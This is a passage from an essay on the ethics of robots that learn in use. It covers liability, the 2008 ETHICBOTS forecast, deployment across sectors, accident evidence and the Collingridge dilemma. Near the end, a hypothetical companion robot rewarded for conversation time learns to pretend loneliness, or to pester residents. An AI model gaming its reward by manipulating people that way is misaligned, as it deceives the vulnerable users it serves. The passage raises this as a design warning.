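The case would be less clear without the August update. If the owner's lessons alone had made the robot dangerous, the company could argue that the owner, rather than the company, had changed the product. The neighbour could answer that the company wrote the learning software and could still update it. The recitals support the neighbour's argument because they mention machine-learning algorithms among the software for which makers remain liable after sale. But the neighbour would still have to convince the court that the robot was defective, and the company might persuade the court that a robot that learns to walk a little faster at its owner's request is as safe as people can expect.

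The neighbour's case also depends on whether the laundry robot counts as machinery or as a household appliance. If it is machinery, she could try to show that it broke the rule against learning hazardous settings. If she succeeded, the court would have to presume that the robot was defective unless the company proved otherwise. If it is an appliance, she would have to show that it broke more general safety rules or prove the defect in another way.

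Finally, the evidence may no longer exist. The robot could have changed its policy several times between the accident and the first letter from the neighbour's lawyer. If the company refuses to hand over an old version it still has, the court must presume a defect. But if the robot overwrote that version, the company has nothing to disclose, and the directive doesn't specify what the court should conclude.

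## Why learning robots were called a distant possibility, and whether they still are

In April 2008, the ETHICBOTS researchers presented their case studies and called learning robots and robot companions "somewhat more distant possibilities" than some of the others. They considered street-cleaning robots, surgical robots and unmanned combat aircraft imminent.

The researchers ranked ethical issues by imminence (how soon a technology will be in use), novelty (how far it raises questions that people haven't already settled for older technologies), and social pervasiveness (how widely it will affect ordinary life). A technology can score very differently on each. A street-sweeping robot was close to use in 2008 and would affect many people, but we already know from lorries how to decide who pays if it scratches a car. The laundry robot was much further off, but it raised the new question of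 who should be responsible for a habit it had learned from its owner.

The researchers included learning robots despite their low score for imminence because they wanted to encourage ethical work before the robots arrived. They did not mean "distant" to suggest that this work could wait.

One weakness of the ranking is that it compares jobs, such as cleaning streets and operating on patients, with learning, which is a way of getting better at a job. A street-cleaning robot could learn its route from experience, and a combat aircraft could learn to recognise targets. Each machine would then count as both imminent and distant under the ranking.

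### Why learning seemed slow

The argument that learning robots were a distant possibility depended on what each of the main kinds of machine learning required. In supervised learning, the robot needs examples that a trainer has labeled with the right answers, and labeling is slow. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, and a trainer who takes two seconds to label each one would need 20 hours.

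Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data, but a person still has to interpret those patterns. A kitchen robot might sort the family's dishes into five groups by colour, when what matters is which ones can go in the dishwasher. Even if it found the right groups, somebody would have to tell it which dishes were safe to put in.

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, but the robot has to make many slow attempts, and designers had to give it a very simple model of the world. The cup robot in the nursery could manage with two numbers because it had only two routes. Suppose a kitchen robot describes its situation by ten features, such as the position of the nearest cup, and each feature can have ten values. That makes ten billion possible situations. Trying four actions in each, at one second per action, would take almost 1,270 years.

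A robot could learn either with a lot of human help or alone in a world much simpler than a kitchen, so it seemed that robots wouldn't soon be learning by themselves among people.

This is a good argument about robots that learn alone, but it doesn't rule out selling a robot that learns with help. A family supplies a kind of label whenever someone presses "too slow", and a company can pay people to supply the rest. The argument also covers only one robot at a time, not the possibility of a company collecting experience from thousands of robots and doing the training itself.

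By 2026, engineers had found ways around much of the slowness. When a person operates a robot by remote control, the recording already contains the right movement for each moment, so nobody has to label it afterwards. A network that learns to predict the next camera image doesn't need a labeller either, because its prediction can be compared with the image the camera records next.

Interpretation has become easier because large robot models learn from images paired with words. A robot can find a mug when asked, without anyone first explaining that a group of similar objects are mugs, because people already did that interpreting when they wrote the words. But those words don't describe the particular family a robot works for, so it still has to learn, for example, that the blue mug belongs to a grandfather who won't drink from any other.

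The premises about reinforcement learning are now the least accurate. What a neural network learns in one situation affects what it does in similar ones, so it doesn't have to visit ten billion situations separately. It can also start from a policy that already works fairly well. The DayDreamer robot that learned to walk in about an hour built its own model of the world from its sensor data, so no designer had to simplify the world for it by hand. When 96 robots practise packing boxes at the same time, they can complete months of one robot's working hours in a day.

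Even those robots needed people to supervise them while they practised. The ETHICBOTS researchers were right that robots would need human help to learn, but this has delayed learning robots less than one might have expected, because companies have been willing to pay for the help.

### What others expected at the time

Two years earlier, another group of European researchers had treated learning as a problem for the near future. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) covered only developments that were reasonably foreseeable within a decade. It left out robot consciousness, free will and emotions, which Veruggio considered premature. He expected that "in a few years" people would live with robots that had self-knowledge and autonomy, in the engineering sense of those words. These robots would learn about the objects and people around them, and about their own behaviour, partly by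 trial and error.

The roadmap lists unpredictable behaviour from machine learning as a problem for both military and household robots, so its contributors thought learning could affect many kinds of robot, including one that ETHICBOTS would call imminent. The two groups knew of each other's work. ETHICBOTS was on the programme when the roadmap's contributors met in Genoa in early 2006.

Whether the roadmap or ETHICBOTS was right depends on what counts as a learning robot. By 2016, when the roadmap's decade ended, a family could buy a robot vacuum cleaner that made a map, but not a general household robot that kept changing how it moved around people. ETHICBOTS made the better forecast on that point. But Veruggio also describes Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which developed a "personality" through interaction with its owner. Sony had sold more than 150,000 since May 1999, at over $2,000 each. If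 adapting to an owner counts as learning, people had learning robots at home nine years before ETHICBOTS called them distant.

Marino and Tamburrini wrote in 2006 that responsibility for learning robots "may soon become practically significant". Their reasons for taking up the issue early were that researchers were working steadily to bring robots into homes and offices, and that programmers were already using many of the same learning methods in software agents. A software agent that guesses what its user wants, and acts on the guess before anyone can check it, raises some of the same questions as a learning robot.

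In 2006, Tamburrini expected the issue to arise soon, and in 2008 a project he took part in called it "more distant". The two claims are compatible because "more distant" is a comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved what the roadmap calls the first completely robotic surgery device in July 2000. Even a robot five years away would have been more distant than a machine surgeons were already using.

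### Four meanings of "distant"

A technology can be distant because nobody has shown that it works, nobody sells it, few people have it, or it hasn't yet hurt anyone. These reasons can stop applying decades apart. Researchers showed that cars could drive themselves on public roads in the 1980s and 1990s, long before anyone could hail a driverless taxi.

In the laboratory, learning robots weren't distant even in 2008. Nate Kohl and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, reported in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004) that Aibos had learned to walk faster through trial and error. The robots walked back and forth across a field for about three hours, timing themselves and trying small changes to their gait. The resulting gait was faster than any that people had tuned by hand for the Aibo. Also in 2004, Matthias published his story of an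 Aibo that learns to gallop, and the walking part of it was realistic.

Kohl and Stone's Aibos, though, learned on an empty field as part of an experiment. To find out how far learning has spread into ordinary use, we have to look at the robots that companies sell. This is difficult because a company that says its robots "learn" may mean that they store a map, receive updates from the manufacturer, or change their own policies.

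#### Homes

Many household robots do some limited learning while in use. Since 2018, some of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners have been able to remember the layout of a home, and owners can name the rooms and mark places to avoid. But to recognise a sock or a charging cable, they rely on a network that the company trains on pictures and sends out in an update. The Aibo that Sony launched in 2018 adapts to the people it lives with, much as the original did, but it weighs only about two kilograms and can't do much damage whatever it learns.

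More capable household robots depend heavily on people. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000. If the robot couldn't do a chore, the owner could let a 1X employee operate it remotely, and the company planned to use these sessions to teach it. The ETHICBOTS researchers thought the need for a human trainer would hold learning robots back, but 1X includes the trainer as part of the product. As in Physical Intelligence's work with Weave on folding laundry, the robot would be retrained between releases.

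#### Warehouses

Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. It also announced DeepFleet, a model that directs how the robots travel through its warehouses, and said the model would keep improving as it learned from more data. It is unclear from the announcement whether the model changes by itself during a shift or whether engineers train and test each new version. The difference could matter a lot to a worker crossing the warehouse floor, because a model that changes by itself might alter the robots' traffic mid-shift without anyone having decided that it should.

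Warehouses are a good place for robots to learn. The company owns the robots and the building, can keep people out of some areas, and can count dropped parcels automatically. Robots that learn while they work could therefore become common there well before they do in homes, and outsiders might not notice.

#### Surgery

With the da Vinci system, the best-known surgical robot, the surgeon decides where to cut. The surgeon moves controls at a console, and the robot reproduces those movements with small instruments inside the patient. This was true in 2008, when ETHICBOTS called surgical robots imminent, and it is still the usual arrangement.

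Robots that learn to perform surgery exist in laboratories. In 2025 a group led from Johns Hopkins University described SRT-H, a robot that had learned from recordings of surgeons. It successfully carried out a stage of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside the body, and could recover from some of its mistakes. But it had finished learning before the test. A hospital would have good reason to prefer that arrangement, since few patients would agree to let a robot try something new on them.

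#### Roads

Self-driving cars learn from experience on a large scale, mainly through retraining. Tesla collects recordings from customers' cars, uses its own computers to train new networks, and sends these out as software updates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also develops new versions of its software centrally and tests them in simulation before release, so trouble at a junction in the morning doesn't normally change how a taxi drives that afternoon.

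Companies correct faults in a way that fits this arrangement. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 taxis because some had driven past stopped school buses. Such a recall makes sense only if many cars run the same version, which the company can replace in all of them. If each taxi had been changing its own policy for a year, Waymo would have had to find out which ones were faulty.

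#### How common learning in use has become

As far as companies' descriptions show, most robots that people can buy or ride in have policies that change between releases rather than during use. During use, the robots usually update something narrower, such as a map, a list of familiar faces or a preferred spot for the charging station. These descriptions are a poor source, though, because makers have little reason to tell customers whether a policy changes during use or between releases, and a maker could be doing more than it announces.

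There is some reason to expect this to last. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports on a September 2023 seminar where the roboticist Michael Milford described robotics as both maturing and stalling because deployment is so hard. He thought it increasingly likely that only some robots would be fully automated and unsupervised, and that many others would work with people who could help them.

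Milford argued that such robots need to know when they don't know something. Suppose one robot gets 95% of its decisions right but never notices its mistakes, while another gets 93% right but recognises nine out of ten of its mistakes in time to ask for help. In 1,000 decisions, the first makes 50 mistakes that nobody catches. The second makes 70 but asks for help with 63, leaving 7 uncaught. Where mistakes are dangerous, the less accurate robot is much better, provided that someone answers when it asks.

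This could also make it more common for robots to learn while in use. A robot that asks for help whenever it is unsure collects corrections in the situations where it needs them, and its maker will be tempted to let it learn from them immediately.

### Looking for accidents

No published investigation appears to have traced a physical injury to a robot changing its own policy at work. The nearest well-known case is Tay, a chatbot without a body.

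Robots have hurt people in other ways. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger when he reached for the board too soon. Nobody blamed learning for the injury, which happened because the robot was strong enough to break a finger and didn't stop when a hand was in the way.

Machine learning was involved in a much more serious accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. The designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Nothing in the Board's findings suggests that the car had been learning as it drove, and the faults were already in the software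 when the journey began.

Retraining has caused a different kind of harm, through the recordings it requires. *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2022 that workers labelling pictures from test versions of a Roomba, to train its software, had shared intimate ones on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the people in the homes had agreed to be recorded, but they presumably hadn't agreed to have the pictures shared. The harm came from the need for human labels, which in 2008 had seemed to be a reason why learning robots were distant.

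The lack of recorded injuries from learning in use is only weak evidence that it is safe. If 2,000 robots work for a year without an injury, the same calculation as for a test without failures puts the injury rate below about 1.5 per 1,000 robots per year, with 95% confidence. But this assumes that we would hear about every injury and know that learning had caused it. If the chance of that is q, the limit for N robots becomes

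3/(N × q)

If q is one in ten, the limit for the same 2,000 robots rises to 15 injuries per 1,000 robots a year. At that rate, a million robots would injure 15,000 people a year.

The true value of q may well be low. A family that finds a bruise on a toddler's arm will probably report that the robot bumped into the child, if they report anything. To show that learning was responsible, someone would have to compare the policy the robot was running that day with an earlier one, and the robot may have stored neither. So accidents caused by learning in use could begin some time before anybody recognises one.

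### Present problems or early work

Someone with a small budget for robot ethics could reasonably start with the robots that are already hurting people. Better emergency stops on ordinary machines would have done more for the boy in Moscow than thinking about robots that learn. These machines also endanger people now, while forecasts about future robots are often wrong, as the roadmap's "few years" was.

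Tamburrini (2015), in *On the ethical framing of research programs in robotics*, shares some of this impatience. He warns against speculative ethics, which focuses on new problems in scenarios we cannot reach with present science. His example is the moral responsibility of robots themselves, since building a robot that could be a moral agent is neither a working hypothesis of current research nor a foreseeable result of it. Claims about the distant future can also mislead the public. Scientists talking to one another know whether a colleague means a goal for next year or a vision for next century, but newspaper readers may not. They expect too much, are disappointed and then dismiss the whole field.

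But Tamburrini thinks some distant goals deserve ethicists' attention. He discusses RoboCup, a competition whose founders want a team of robots to beat the human world champions at football. They admit that this may take decades, if not centuries. The goal already affects research, because it leads to smaller goals for each year's tournament, such as recognising how the other team plays. The idea of uploading a human mind into a robot hasn't led to a similar series of achievable steps. He thinks this difference matters more than how far away the goal is. He draws a comparison with the Moon landing, which people had imagined for centuries, in works such as Jules Verne's novel, before the Apollo programme turned it into a series of engineering problems.

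By this test, learning robots deserved attention in 2008, however distant they were, because researchers were already working on smaller problems that would lead to them. Kohl and Stone's walking Aibos, for example, came out of RoboCup research.

Tamburrini also criticises ethicists who look only at products that are about to go on sale. By then, they may understand a product well but have lost the chance to influence its design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attempts to control new technologies usually come only after some damage. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, a paper on the ethics of human-robot interaction, calls for insights that are "anticipatory, not belated". It asks whether a talking Barbie doll is meant only for idle chat or to steer small children in some direction, which parents would want to know before their children had spent much time with it.

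Care for elderly people shows how thinking about a distant goal can change what engineers build now. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 against any use of robots in such care, because the machines would probably reduce the little human contact that many frail people have. In a 2012 survey, 60% of EU citizens wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people or disabled people. The roboticist Tony Prescott replied to such worries that a robot with a screen and camera can help people who can't leave home see more of their friends. Tamburrini notes that both sides want to protect elderly people's social lives, so he suggests that engineers work on robots that connect people and avoid robots that simulate feelings.

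Learning would make that advice harder to follow. Suppose a maker rewards a companion robot for each minute a resident spends talking to it. If residents stay longer when the robot says it is lonely, it will learn to say so more often, even though nobody programmed it to pretend. The ETHICBOTS researchers put companions and learning robots in the same distant group, and a companion that learns in use combines the problems of both. A designer who anticipates this can choose another reward, such as the number of calls the resident makes to friends, though the robot might then learn to pester the resident to make them.

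#### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

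Suppose a company plans to sell 10,000 robots. Preventing a certain problem at the design stage costs €5 per robot, or €50,000 in total. Correcting it after sale costs €200 per robot, or €2 million. Even without counting possible injuries, prevention saves money on average if the chance of the problem is above 2.5%.

But the company doesn't know which problem it will have. Suppose its engineers can imagine 100 problems, each with a 1% chance of occurring. Preventing all of them costs €5 million, while waiting and correcting the ones that occur costs €2 million on average. On these figures, it should wait, although some customers would break their wrists as a result.

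A third option is close to what Collingridge recommended: when we can't foresee the effects of a technology, we can try to keep it easy to correct. Suppose the company spends €50 per robot, or €500,000 altogether, on saved versions, a way to restore them and a switch that turns learning off. If these measures reduce the cost of a later correction from €200 to €20 per robot, the expected cost of corrections falls to €200,000. The total is then €700,000, much less than under either of the other plans, and the company doesn't have to guess what will go wrong.

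The figures are invented, and a different set could favour waiting, but they suggest that early work on learning robots can usefully prepare for general problems without predicting specific faults. A philosopher in 2008 could have foreseen that a robot might learn something bad and that somebody would then want to know what it had learned and how to undo it, even though they could hardly have foreseen that a speed button might make a robot hurry round corners. The 2006 roadmap's proposal for a black box required only that general kind of foresight.

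These figures don't account for the risk that rules written too soon will fit the technology badly. If a law had been written in 2008 around the three kinds of learning that ETHICBOTS considered, it might have regulated the individual robot and its trainer but overlooked a company that retrains a whole fleet. Marino and Tamburrini suggested involving people besides engineers in writing the rules, and asking who benefits from learning robots and whether access to them is fair. Those questions are less likely to go out of date than a description of the technology.

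#### Near-term and long-term

AI researchers have had a similar argument about priorities, often splitting into two camps. One works on present harms such as biased decisions, and the other on what much more capable systems might do. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh call this division a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. Decisions about today's systems affect which systems come later and who controls them.

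Any update to a driverless taxi may contain a fault, so engineers already need a reliable way to restore an earlier policy. If taxis later learn in use, engineers can adapt that method to restore each car's own earlier policy.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions that people may disagree about: whether to study existing or future capabilities, whether to focus on immediate or lasting effects, and how certain and how extreme a problem should be before anyone works on it. A researcher concerned with the effects of present technology in fifty years fits neither label.

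The labels have been ambiguous in robotics too. Veruggio divides roboticists into those with no interest in ethics, those interested in short-term questions and those interested in long-term ones. His example of a long-term question is the digital divide between rich and poor countries, which already existed in 2006, so by "long-term" he meant broad and lasting. When the ETHICBOTS researchers called learning robots distant, however, they meant that the technology would arrive later.

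On Prunkl and Whittlestone's account, learning robots are not clearly a near-term or a long-term concern. The capability exists, but most of its effects on ordinary homes haven't happened yet. A robot that learns in use will almost certainly come to behave differently from the version its maker tested, but it is very uncertain how often anyone will get hurt. The typical injury may be a broken wrist, which is bad for the person hurt but not catastrophic, although a fault in a policy shared by many robots could cause a great many such injuries in one week.

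Two people could therefore agree about when learning robots will be common and still disagree about whether to work on them now. Someone who wants to prevent the most injuries this year should probably work on ordinary robots and cars. But an engineer designing a robot this year has to decide whether it will save its old policies, and the robot may still be in somebody's kitchen in 2040.
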